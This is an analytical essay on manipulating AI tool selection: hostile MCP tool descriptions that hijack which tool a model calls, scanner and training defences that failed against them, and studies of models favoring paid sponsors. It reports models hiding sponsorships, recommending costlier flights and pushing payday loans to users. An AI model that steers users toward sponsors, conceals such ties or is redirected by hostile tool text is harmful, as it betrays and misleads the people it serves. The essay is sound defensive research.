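The MCP Registry is stricter about names. According to its documentation, a server's name begins with a web domain in reverse order or with a GitHub account, and the publisher has to prove control of it, so only someone who controls kayak.com could publish a server whose name begins with "com.kayak". A check like this would have helped with the two copies of Upskillr in ChatGPT's 2023 store, which ran from different domains.

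Proving control of a domain or GitHub account takes an honest publisher little effort, but the check leaves several gaps. An attacker can register a similar domain or account and prove control of that. The check also covers the server's name but not the names of its tools. A coding agent that installs a package directly from npm bypasses the registry, and the packages that squatted on official server names in June 2026 relied on agents doing this.

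OpenAI also requires developers to verify their identity and their connection to any business they publish for. Anthropic requires developers to confirm that they control the domains their software connects to. Both checks make it harder to pose as a company such as Kayak and give the platform someone to hold responsible, but neither shows whether a tool's description is fair.

### Why a scanner finds little in a sales description

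Directories and users can also scan tool descriptions for signs of an attack. Shi and colleagues tested three general detection methods against their attack, ToolHijacker. In one of these, known-answer detection, a model is told to repeat a fixed phrase and ignore the tool description that follows. If the reply lacks the phrase, the description probably contained an instruction that overrode the first one.

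The second method measures perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a language model. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to word i after reading the words before it, then for n words:

Perplexity = exp( −[log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ] / n )

If every word in a text has a probability of 1 in 20, the text has a perplexity of 20. Garbled text and abrupt changes of subject raise perplexity. The scanner flags any description whose perplexity is above a threshold, which Shi and colleagues set by measuring 100 honest descriptions. The third method calculates perplexity for short stretches of text, so that a long, normal description doesn't mask one strange phrase.

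Other scanners, made specifically for MCP, combine lists of suspicious words with a language model's judgment. In tests by Shi and colleagues and by Dai and colleagues, scanners missed most hostile descriptions that sounded natural, though they were better at catching conspicuous commands. People in these tests found the most natural hostile descriptions about as unsuspicious as honest ones.

All these methods look for something out of place, such as an order that has nothing to do with the tool. Suppose FareDesk's description reads, "Compares budget airlines and shows the full price with baggage." That sentence is on topic, contains no orders to the model, and might have been written by an honest developer. If the description is part of an attack, the evidence is outside its wording. The claim may be false, the code may steal data, or the developer may have tried hundreds of versions and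 kept the one that drew the most requests.

A scanner could instead compare each description with what the tool does, but it would flag many descriptions written in good faith. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) concludes that MCP descriptions often misstate or leave out important parts of a tool's behavior. Even if a scanner wrongly flagged only 1 percent of descriptions in a library the size of ToolBench, which has 9,650 tools, reviewers would have to clear about 97 legitimate tools to find perhaps one malicious one.

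*MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) identifies two more weaknesses in existing MCP security tools. These security tools examine descriptions or calls one at a time, so they miss attacks that combine several harmless-looking tools. They also check at a single moment, and a server can change afterwards.

### Training the model to ignore instructions

Developers can also train the model to resist injected text. StruQ divides the model's input into a trusted prompt and untrusted data, and trains the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to injected text so that it prefers the safe ones. Shi and colleagues cite results in which SecAlign reduced the success rate of prompt injection to nearly zero.

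Neither worked well against ToolHijacker. Each row of the table shows results from 700 requests for the version of the attack that needs only a stand-in model's answers. In the remaining cases, the model refused or gave no valid answer.

| Model trained with | Library | Right tool chosen | Hostile tool chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | MetaTool | 0.14% | 99.71% |
| StruQ | ToolBench | 6.71% | 92.71% |
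| SecAlign | MetaTool | 3.29% | 96.71% |
| SecAlign | ToolBench | 8.71% | 90.43% |

SecAlign did slightly better, and Shi and colleagues report that it also lowered the attack's success more than StruQ did, compared with the same models before this training. But models with either defence still chose the hostile tool for at least nine requests in ten. The prompt also used a third defence throughout, known as sandwich prevention. It repeated the task's instructions after the tool descriptions, which is meant to stop the model from being distracted by the text in between.

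Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to descriptions that discuss the task and the tool's function without obvious commands. This is hard to fix because a model selecting a tool has little to go on besides the descriptions, so it can't disregard them the way it can safely ignore every instruction on a web page it is summarizing. Training it to ignore commands doesn't help it distinguish accurate descriptions from misleading ones.

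### Choosing evenly among suitable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues instead took the final choice away from the main model. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and lists every tool that can handle it. Ordinary code then picks one of these at random and passes only that tool to the main model. Each of the |S| tools on the small model's list has a 1/|S| chance of being picked, regardless of how its description is worded or where it appeared in the original list.

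With GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced API bias, the measure of how unevenly a model chooses among equivalent tools, from 33.8 to 10.8 percent. Position bias fell from 42.2 to 7.9 percent. Simpler changes were much less effective. Making GPT-3.5's output as random as the settings allowed reduced its average bias only from about 35 to 28.5 percent, and rewording the instructions changed which tools it favored, but it still favored some over others.

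The researchers also tested the filter on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools it listed, 99.6 percent were suitable, but it found only 88.6 percent of the suitable tools, and it did worst when there were just two. The published rates imply that it listed only one of the two in 137 of 300 such requests, or 46 percent. In those cases, the random draw had no effect because only one tool was left.

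Blankenstein and colleagues did not test the method with hostile tools. If the filter always let a hostile tool through and never excluded a legitimate one, the draw would limit the attacker's share as shown below. The third column repeats the results from Dai and colleagues' tests, in which Llama 3.3 70B made the choice itself.

| Hostile tools | Legitimate tools that fit | Hostile share, model chooses | Hostile share, even draw |
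|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88.65% | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 75.88% | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 95.03% | 75% |

If a platform chooses at random, with equal odds, among tools that do the same job, an attacker gains nothing from persuasive wording but can still gain by publishing duplicates. An attacker with three tools has three chances of being picked, and the MCP Registry doesn't remove servers for doing the same thing as others. A platform could limit this by randomly choosing a publisher first and then one of that publisher's tools, provided it knows which tools come from the same publisher.

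The filter can also be attacked, because it is a language model that reads descriptions. Suppose Kayak and FareDesk are the only suitable tools and the filter lists just one of them 46 percent of the time. If FareDesk's wording made the filter choose it in all of those cases, FareDesk would receive that 46 percent of requests plus half of the remaining 54 percent, or about 73 percent.

For users, the main drawback of a random draw is that it ignores quality. The method works well for a user who wants a flight to Oslo and has no preference between two equally good services, but poorly for one who wants the cheapest fare, unless the platform has reliable price data to use in the filter. The method also requires an extra model call for each choice and gives developers less reason to improve a tool that is already good enough to make the list.

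### Rewriting descriptions neutrally

A platform could let the model choose the tool but rewrite the developers' descriptions first, keeping the facts, dropping the praise, and putting every tool in the same format. Wang's results suggest that this could work against ordinary promotion, since the two small OpenAI models split their choices almost evenly when both descriptions were neutral. But Wang wrote those neutral descriptions for the experiment, so the results don't show how well a platform could rewrite thousands of real ones.

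The new text would also still have to explain what each tool does. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled descriptions and the notes on input fields, Gemini's choices became less even, with a bias of 42 to 43 percent. Without this information, the model seems to rely on other cues, such as field names.

Rewriting a description doesn't verify its claims. "Covers 40 budget airlines" would still be presented as a fact even if FareDesk covered four. Another language model would probably do the rewriting, and hostile text could mislead that model too. Developers would also have to trust the platform to describe competitors' services as fairly as its own.

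### Showing the tool and asking the user

After the model chooses a tool, the harness can show the user which tool is about to receive which data. In the example of the lawyer's appointment, this would have exposed the call to MeetBoard. The coding program Cline asks for confirmation this way and lets the user read the tool's description, as Dai and colleagues illustrate.

Whether Claude asks the user to confirm a tool call depends on how the developer has labeled the tool. According to Anthropic, a tool marked read-only can run without confirmation for each call, while one marked destructive always prompts the user. These prompts protect people from unwanted deletions, but a flight search is read-only, so if Claude sent a request meant for Kayak to FareDesk, the user might see no prompt even though FareDesk would receive the travel dates.

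Asking the user to confirm every call would close that gap but interrupt them constantly. A task with ten calls would need ten approvals, and a person who clicks through them without reading gets no protection. The confirmation prompt also has to show information that reveals when a call is going to the wrong tool. A copy called "Kayak Flights" has a convincing name, so the publisher's verified domain would be more useful than a description the attacker wrote.

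### Tying a name to one server

If the user has already named a tool, the platform doesn't need the model to choose one. ChatGPT users can pick a connected app from the tools menu or with an @ sign, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT app submissions* (2025). The platform can store each app's server address when the user connects the app, and ordinary code can look up that address whenever the user selects it. The model still fills in the route and date, but rival tools' descriptions don't affect where the request goes.

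If the researchers had selected Tira's plugin explicitly, Jio would not have received the request meant for Tira. Explicit selection can't help a user who connected a fake copy, because the name then reliably leads to the wrong server. It also covers only the call the user asked for. If that tool returns injected text, the model may still make a second call to another tool.

This is somewhat less convenient, because when the named tool's server is down, the request fails and the user has to pick an alternative.

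### Asking again when a description changes

A user's approval applies to the tool as it was that day. Shen and colleagues point out that MCP doesn't require server operators to sign their tool descriptions or fix them to a version, so a server can pass an audit and behave differently later. The program that connects to it can check for changes itself by storing a fingerprint:

Fingerprint = H(tool name, description, input fields, server instructions)

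Here H is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short code and almost certainly gives a different code if even one letter changes. The program recalculates the fingerprint at each connection. If the fingerprint has changed, the program blocks the tool, shows the user what is different and asks for approval again.

The MCP Registry gives only part of this protection. Publishers can't change a version's details there after publishing it, but those details mostly cover where to find the server and how to start it. A remote server sends its tool descriptions directly to the program that connects, and its operator can edit them without changing the registry entry.

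A fingerprint of the description also misses changes in the code, such as the line that made postmark-mcp copy users' emails. Developers have legitimate reasons to edit descriptions often, since OpenAI advises them to rewrite them when the model picks the wrong tool. Each edit would trigger another prompt, and users who see many harmless prompts may stop reading them.

### Giving each tool a separate context

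Iqbal and colleagues proposed limiting what injected text can do by separating the tools, much as a phone's operating system keeps one app from reading another's memory. They later worked with two more colleagues to build a system called SecGPT, which they renamed IsolateGPT.

In IsolateGPT, a central program called the hub receives the user's request and decides which tool should handle it. Each tool runs in its own compartment, called a spoke, with a separate model session and memory. A spoke can't read another tool's text or contact it directly. If it needs something from another tool, it sends a message in a fixed format through the hub, which can ask the user for permission.

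In the example of the lawyer's appointment, the hub would query Daybook's spoke to check whether Thursday at 3 p.m. is free. The model session in that spoke would read the stranger's invitation but could not call MeetBoard directly. It would have to send any such request through the hub, where the user could refuse it.

The protection depends on what the spoke is allowed to send back. If it can return only "free" or "busy", the stranger's text can't reach the hub. A full written summary of the day may include that text, which could then influence the hub's model. Narrow answers are safer, but many useful tasks need more than one word from a tool.

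The researchers reported that IsolateGPT protected against many attacks that worked on a system without isolation, with no loss of functionality. It added less than 30 percent to the running time of three-quarters of the requests they tested, and more to the rest. Its extra permission prompts also burden users in a way that running time doesn't measure.

Even with isolation, the hub has to choose which tool to call first, and if it chooses by reading descriptions, a hostile description can still lead it to the wrong tool. Similarly, in the A2M experiments, restricting what GLM-4.6 could do after reading untrusted output prevented most of the derailments, but the model still usually called the hostile tool.

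The user also has to trust whoever runs the hub. The same company usually sets the directory's rules, filters the tools and decides what a typed name refers to. OpenAI already offers some plugins better placement or proactive suggestions if they prove useful and satisfy users. These rewards may well help people find good tools, but a platform with a financial interest in where requests go could use the same controls to divert them.

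## Would a model choose a tool because someone paid for it?

A commission benefits the company that runs the platform, not the language model. In experiments, a short instruction to favor sponsors led many models to recommend a flight that cost about twice as much as another. A "sponsored" label alone made a model working for a shopper slightly less likely to pick the labeled product. These experiments used products, so applying the results to tools takes some inference.

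### What a platform could earn

In an invented example, a platform handles 1,000 flight bookings a month at $300 each. Kayak pays it a commission of 2 percent, or $6 per booking, and FareDesk pays 5 percent, or $15. If the platform moves 200 bookings from Kayak to FareDesk, it earns 200 × ($15 − $6) = $1,800 more a month.

The platform risks losing users who find out. If all 1,000 bookings had gone through Kayak before, the move raises its monthly income from $6,000 to $7,800, or $7.80 per booking, so it could lose 23 percent of its bookings before it earned less than it did at the start. If each booking also came from a different user paying a $20 monthly subscription, the platform's income would rise from $26,000 to $27,800, and losing 6.5 percent of users would cancel the gain. A platform that relies on commissions therefore has a stronger incentive to make the move than one that relies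 on subscriptions, and either has more to gain if users are unlikely to notice.

Users may well not notice paid influence from the quality of a model's answers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that a model's scores on certain benchmarks fell by only about 2 percent when it had to work advertisements into its replies.

### How money reaches the model

The simplest way for a platform to get a model to favor partners is to include that request in the model's fixed instructions. OpenAI forbids developers from putting such requests in their tools' descriptions, but a platform doesn't have to apply that rule to itself.

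A platform can also sell a place in the ranking. It might list FareDesk first or leave Kayak off the shortlist, and the model would choose from that list without any sign that someone had paid to change it. The influence would be even harder to trace if the platform rewarded the model during training for calling partners' tools, because the preference would be in the model itself and a record of the conversation would contain no instruction to favor them.

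Labeling a tool or product as sponsored is the most transparent path, because the model can take the sponsorship into account. Finally, the platform can influence which questions the assistant asks the user. If they cover baggage and legroom but never price, the answers will tend to favor an expensive flight.

### An instruction to favor sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested the first path on 23 models from seven families. They describe seven situations in which a company's interest conflicts with the user's. The model may have to choose between a cheap product and a sponsored one, handle a request for a seller that isn't a sponsor, or describe two products fairly. It may have to disclose a sponsorship or a sponsored product's flaw. In the other two, a sponsor sells either help with a task the model can do itself or a service likely to harm the user.

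Most of the tests used an assistant on a flight-booking site. The assistant's instructions suggested, but did not require, that it prioritize airlines that paid the site a commission. The researchers chose the sponsors at random so that how well known an airline was couldn't explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

When asked to recommend either a sponsored flight or one at roughly half the price, 18 of the 23 models picked the sponsored flight more than half the time. The table shows five of them. The second and third columns come from a test in which the user asked to book with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. All figures are averages over user types and, where available, reasoning settings.

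| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Brought up a sponsored alternative | Hid the sponsorship when doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 71% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% |

The figure of 74 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus is uncertain, because the paper's text gives lower rates than its table of results.

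The second test resembles the case of a user who names a tool. A model can suggest an alternative without diverting the request, because the user can refuse. Wu and colleagues also detected no false statements about price, duration or stopovers. But the models that brought up a sponsored flight left out the flight's price 21 percent of the time. They also failed to disclose the sponsorship 65 percent of the time on average, which kept users from taking the commission into account when judging the suggestion.

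Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users with signs of wealth (64.1 percent of the time) than to poorer users (48.6 percent). The gap widened when models reasoned before answering.

Two further tests concerned services. When a user asked for help with a math problem, every model solved it, but some also promoted a sponsored study service. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 47 percent of answers and GPT-5.1 in none. In the other test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make short-term, very expensive loans. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested them, despite an instruction to promote them. The other nine models suggested them at least 60 percent of the time.

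### Does a bigger commission buy more recommendations?

If models were tempted in the way a salesperson is, a higher commission should produce more sponsored recommendations. Wu and colleagues checked by giving the models exact commission rates and the user's wealth, and fitting this formula to their choices:

P(sponsored flight) = σ( α − β × extra cost ÷ user's wealth + γ × commission )

The function σ turns any number into a probability. α sets the model's starting tendency to recommend the sponsor, β measures how much the burden on the user lowers that tendency, and γ measures how much the company's earnings raise it. Most models responded to the burden on the user, but their response to the commission was less consistent.

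In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this test with GPT-3.5-turbo. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent never changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by more than 5 points. The rate fell at two of the four levels of user wealth, rose at one and stayed the same at the other. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by 78 to 80 points. This model followed the instruction to favor sponsors almost regardless of how much they paid. A platform that wanted to send more bookings to its best-paying partner would apparently have to name that partner.

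Instructions can also help the user, but not reliably. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended sponsored flights less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended them more, often over 90 percent of the time. When Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment, a similar instruction lowered GPT-4o's rate from 45 to 26 percent.

### A short request that removes most of the effect

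In May 2026, Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments on ten models with openly available weights and on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other flight $500 to $700. They then added one short request to the user's message and ran the test again, with 100 trials per model for each version.

| Added to the user's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
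|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages are rates of sponsored recommendations. The paper's title credits the comparison table, but the most successful request also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone did nearly as well. The table may have helped a little, particularly with the OpenAI models. Much of the improvement probably came from a criterion that the sponsored flight couldn't meet. A user who cares about comfort or reliability has no equally simple rule to give, and Maier and colleagues didn't test such requests.

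Maier and colleagues also didn't try the request on payday loans, where the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. They argue that comparing options can't protect someone in financial distress, who can't shop around, so the model has to refuse. That may be right, but some models might also have stopped promoting a lender if they had to produce a table with interest rates.

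The loan figures come from a search for certain words, including "payday loan", so a reply warning against payday loans would also be counted. The researchers read 30 random replies and estimated that such errors inflated the count by less than 2 percent. A sample of 30 is too small to support that estimate, because even if it contained no errors, the true rate could be close to 10 percent. Even at that rate, the models would have promoted lenders in the great majority of cases.

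The replication confirms that many models favor sponsors when instructed to, but its exact rates are less certain. Language models judged the replies to the flight tests, and for the same 1,000 replies, different judges put the rate of sponsored recommendations at 47, 65 or 71 percent. They disagreed most about concealment, which they found in 5, 34 or 33 percent of cases. The low rates after the comparison request varied little between judges.

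Maier and colleagues also report that their α for GPT-3.5-turbo, 0.81, nearly matches the original 0.86, but the two values are probably on different scales. The α values that Wu and colleagues list all lie between 0 and 1, so they look like probabilities, whereas an α of 0.81 in the replication's formula corresponds to a probability of about 69 percent.

### When the model only sees a label

In an earlier experiment, sponsorship had the opposite effect on models' choices. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built an imitation online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked three models, acting as personal shopping assistants, to choose a product for someone with no particular requirements. They randomized each product's position, price and rating, as well as labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so a label's effect couldn't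 be due to better products carrying it.

They then estimated each feature's effect separately. The table applies those estimates to a bottom-row product that a model would otherwise pick 10 percent of the time. The table's second row adds the effects of the label and the better position, so it is calculated rather than measured.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
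|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Sponsored" label and a move to the top row | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

An advertiser usually pays for a better position as well as getting the ad label. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the better position helps a product far more than the label hurts it, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash the two effects almost cancel out. Allouah and colleagues warn against concluding that advertising hurts sellers. An "Overall Pick" label makes all three models much more likely to choose a product, so a platform that sold that label would gain much more than one that honestly labeled the same product as an ad.

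*CAVEAT* (2026) tested the combined effect of placement and labeling on a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol at its low setting. In its simulated shop, the platform put its preferred products in slots near the top of the results and marked them as sponsored. The model then chose the best product in 63.3 percent of purchases, down from 100 percent. When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, the model went from never buying it to buying it in 48 of 60 trials, so the label gave the user little protection.

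Sellers can add to the effect of ranking through their own wording. Affonso (2026) simulated a market in which the platform learns which positions shopping agents favor and sellers learn which descriptions the agents favor. Together, the two strategies harmed consumers more than twice as much as they would have if they worked independently, even without any agreement between the platform and the sellers. Because the simulation was based on measured biases, it shows a possible mechanism, not what any real marketplace does.

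### Questions and training

*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) separated the model that asks the user a question from the one that recommends a product, and told only the first about the sponsor. In one example, two pairs of headphones have the same battery life, but one is more comfortable and the other is much better on a third feature. The first model asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, and a simulated user truthfully answers comfort. The recommender then picks the comfortable pair, even if the user cares most about the third feature, which nobody mentioned.

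Across 40 test cases, the recommender picked the sponsored product 40 percent of the time after a neutral question. The rate stayed at 40 percent when Li told the questioner only to remain helpful and that the platform would benefit from one product. It rose to 70 percent when the questioner was explicitly ordered to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. Payment can therefore influence a recommendation through the question asked, but in this test it did so only when the platform deliberately slanted the question. All 40 cases were variations on one simple template, so the size of the effect may not hold elsewhere.

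This path is also hard to detect. Another model reviewed 20 of the conversations that contained slanted questions and classified every final recommendation as consistent with what the user had said. It detected the problem only when asked whether the question had covered the important differences.

There is less evidence about training. Wu and colleagues influenced their models only through instructions and mention training as something still to test. The nearest evidence is about models choosing their own maker's products. *The Quiet Bundling*, an article on the Free Systems blog, reports that when given a free choice, Claude used the programming kit from its maker, Anthropic, more than 80 percent of the time, and OpenAI's Codex nearly always used OpenAI's. When told that the other company's kit was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude didn't.

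This could have happened without either company intending it. A model may simply have seen more examples of its maker's products in training, and Blankenstein and colleagues showed that repeated mentions of a tool in training text can make a model choose it more often. Still, the results suggest that a model can prefer one supplier without any instruction or label, and that telling it about a better option doesn't always remove the preference.

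### Why an instruction and a label have opposite effects

In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the sponsorship came with a request from the company that deployed the model, and developers train models to give such requests special weight. In the imitation shop, the model was working for the shopper, and "sponsored" was only a fact about a product. A shopper's assistant has good reason to discount an advertisement, because payment is no evidence that the product suits the shopper.

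If this explanation is right, the penalty for a sponsored label should shrink when the model is told that it works for the platform. In 2026, Davood Wadi and Yu Ma ran an experiment that, according to Li, varied whom a shopping agent acted for. Their paper's title, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For? Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders*, states a result in the expected direction.

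The studies also differ in ways unrelated to the model's role. Allouah and colleagues used older models and a choice of eight products, while Wu and colleagues offered two flights with a large difference in price. Measuring how much of the contrast the role explains would require an experiment that changes only the role.

### What carries over to tools

Wu, Maier, Allouah, Li and their colleagues all tested which product a model recommends or buys, as did *CAVEAT*. The study-service test came closest to a choice of tool, because the model could do the work itself or send the user elsewhere, but the model didn't call an outside service. *The Quiet Bundling* covers software that a model calls, but nobody paid for the preference. Wu and colleagues say future tests should cover tool use.

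The ranking results probably carry over best to tool choice. Faghih and colleagues found that models choosing between two identical tools often favor one position in the list, so a platform that sold that position would be selling a larger share of requests. The penalty for a sponsored label also has a fair chance of carrying over, because it persisted when Allouah and colleagues replaced the shop's web page with a plain text list of products, much like the list of tools a model receives.

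An instruction to favor sponsors might work even better with tools than with flights. In the flight tests, the model was given the prices, and the sponsored option cost twice as much, which led some models not to recommend it. A model choosing between Kayak and FareDesk has no fares yet, so it has less reason to go against the instruction. The request for a neutral table, which worked so well for Maier and colleagues, would also be less effective, because if the model had called only FareDesk, the table would contain only FareDesk's flights.

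A direct test would not be difficult. A researcher could give a model two tools with identical descriptions, vary the order in which they are listed, and either instruct the model to favor one or label that one "sponsored". The user requests would name the other tool, give a criterion for choosing, or express no preference. Comparing the results would show whether the model favors the sponsored tool even against the user's wishes or only when the user has left the choice open.

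### Does an assistant owe its user loyalty?

People who hire a broker or a lawyer let someone else make decisions that they can't fully check, so the law imposes duties of loyalty and disclosure on brokers and lawyers. Some argue that an assistant that chooses tools for its user is in the same position. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) suggests that technical standards for online commerce could hold software to these duties more strictly than human agents hold themselves. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) warns that developers may steer agents toward the developers' own interests, and that consumers may suffer harm they can't see.

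The usual reply is that advertising pays for services people would otherwise have to buy, and that sponsorship is acceptable if the user knows about it. Some critics of the industry allow for sponsorship that is disclosed. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sally Hubbard asks policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when an agent works for a corporation.

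How much a disclosure helps depends largely on whether the user can still act on it. Someone who reads "sponsored" beside a recommended flight can ask for others. With a tool call, the notice has to come before FareDesk receives the user's travel dates. The platform also can't leave the notice to the model, because models often failed to disclose sponsorships in the flight tests. The harness could display it instead.

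Disclosing sponsorship does little for a user who gave a criterion. If someone asks for the cheapest flight and gets a more expensive one marked "sponsored", the label is honest, but the assistant still hasn't done what the user asked. The case for sponsorship is strongest when the user has no preference and two tools are equally good, because letting payment decide between them does the user little harm. But someone has to judge whether the tools are equal, and the platform that takes the money has a reason to say they are.

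## Where do paid placements already reach tool-using models, and is the user told?

Some tools already return paid placements in the results a model reads, usually without a label. Few public tools do this. ChatGPT also carries ads, but OpenAI shows them below the answer and says the model can't see them. In both cases, advertisers pay to have a product or link shown. No platform is known to sell the choice of tool.

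### A search for ads on public MCP servers

The main evidence is *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a census of MCP servers. The researchers searched public sources where server operators might leave traces, including package registries, web certificate records, 41 directories, configuration files on GitHub and advertising networks' documentation. They found 332,130 remote server addresses and sent each one MCP's opening message on November 12, 2026. Of these, 101,363 responded without requiring a login and listed what they offered.

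The researchers searched the servers' descriptions for signs of advertising, such as a statement that the operator earns commissions. They also called tools that appeared only to read data, with requests a language model wrote for each one. This gave them usable results from 79,892 servers. Keywords alone would have raised many false alarms, since "ad" also matches Microsoft's Active Directory and "sponsor" matches clinical trials. Language models therefore checked the most suspicious servers and samples of the rest against written definitions, and a server counted only if two models agreed.

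Of the 101,363 open servers, 579 (0.57 percent) showed evidence of advertising. 495 servers declared it in their descriptions and 226 returned ads when called, with 142 in both groups. The total therefore includes 353 servers that mentioned advertising but returned no confirmed ad. The number that return ads is probably higher than 226, because the researchers checked only samples of the less suspicious servers. They estimate that 496 servers return ads, based on scaling up one model's labels.

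Ads were even rarer in packages that people run on their own computers. Only 52 of 122,656 packages added paid content to their results.

### Who places the ads

Pouryousef and colleagues confirmed 173 advertising networks aimed at AI agents, but only ten servers mentioned one in their descriptions. They classify 107 of the networks, including OpenAI's own ad business, as serving ads only in chat apps and the programs that run agents, not through tools. Another 27 have their own MCP servers, and 39 supply code that other developers can add.

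Operators placed 54.4 percent of the ads themselves, and the source of another 41.7 percent is unknown. Operators were the best-supported source on about half of the 226 servers (116 or 117, depending on the section of the paper). Their own ads are the easiest to trace, so networks may account for more than these figures show.

Most of the operators' ads are affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission if somebody buys through them. These links don't necessarily change what the tool recommends. One server, wem3.ai, sends users to shops through its own redirect and may list the same products it would without a commission. Sponsored items are more troubling because the operator adds them to the results, which can change the products the model receives and their order. The researchers found operators adding them on only nine servers.

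### What the model learns about an ad

The researchers checked 6,499 ads for five kinds of information drawn from European and US disclosure rules.

| What the ad reveals | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| Who the advertiser is | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship, such as a commission | 28.7% |
| An explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| A separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Why the tool selected this ad | 5.5% |
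| None of these | 42.2% |

Even these figures may be too favorable, because the census counted an item as an ad only if something showed a paid relationship, such as a label or an affiliate code in its link. If a shop paid an operator in cash for first place and neither left a trace, the census counted the result as unpaid.

The links are no more informative. Of the 6,499 links, 64.9 percent hid their destination, mostly behind a redirect on the operator's own site. A model reading such a link sees the operator's address and perhaps a code, but not which shop it leads to. The model could open the link to find out, but that might register a click that an advertiser pays for. For this reason, the researchers didn't open any of the links.

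Many tools change their ads to suit the request. To measure this, the researchers compared the ads in two responses, A and B, using Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = (number of ads in both responses) ÷ (number of ads in either response)

If each response contains four ads and they share three, the two responses contain five different ads, so J is 3/5, or 0.6. When the researchers repeated the same request to a tool, J averaged 0.938. The average fell by 0.42 when they changed the topic and by 0.40 when they kept the topic but changed the purpose, for example by asking to buy something instead of asking about it generally. Changing the topic made no difference for 45 percent of the tools but replaced nearly all the ads for 29 percent. No tool changed its disclosure when the purpose changed.

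The counts are a lower bound on advertising in MCP because another 159,724 servers required credentials, the two largest directories blocked automated collection, and the researchers sent their requests from one location on a few dates. They couldn't verify that anyone had paid for a particular ad. They also had no data on how many people use each server, so the counts don't measure how many people see the ads.

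### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). Ads appear only on the Free and low-cost Go plans. Free users can turn them off if they accept lower usage limits.

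According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and appear below the answer with a label. By default the model can't see them, though a user can share an ad with it and ask questions. By contrast, an ad in an MCP result enters the model's context before the model writes its answer.

Pouryousef and colleagues know of only one audit of ads in a chatbot that the public uses, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* by Lurie and colleagues (2026). It found that ChatGPT showed ads below the response and separate from the generated text, which matches OpenAI's description.

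OpenAI's claim that ads never influence answers is harder to check from outside. A researcher could ask the same questions from accounts with and without ads, but this comparison would miss any bias toward advertisers that affected both groups equally. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes widespread speculation among users who believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's responses. Their suspicion shows that a policy of separating ads from answers doesn't reassure everyone, but it isn't evidence that ads influence the answers.

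Money does affect which ad appears. In February, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first. The help page now says that it considers advertisers' bids as well as relevance. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the system as a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the usual form of such an auction:

Score = bid × relevance

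Price per click = runner-up's score ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose FareDesk bids $3 per click with a relevance of 0.5, and Kayak bids $2 with a relevance of 0.9. Multiplying bid by relevance gives FareDesk 1.5 and Kayak 1.8, so Kayak wins and pays 1.5 ÷ 0.9, or about $1.67 per click. The auction determines only which ad appears below the answer, and neither company's bid affects which tool the model calls.

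OpenAI is adding new ad formats to ChatGPT. In November, Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had started showing an ad while generating an image, then removing the ad when the image was ready. One user who saw an ad for dog food said his conversation had nothing to do with dogs. In September, Schwartz's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user click an ad to start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business.

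### Other companies' positions

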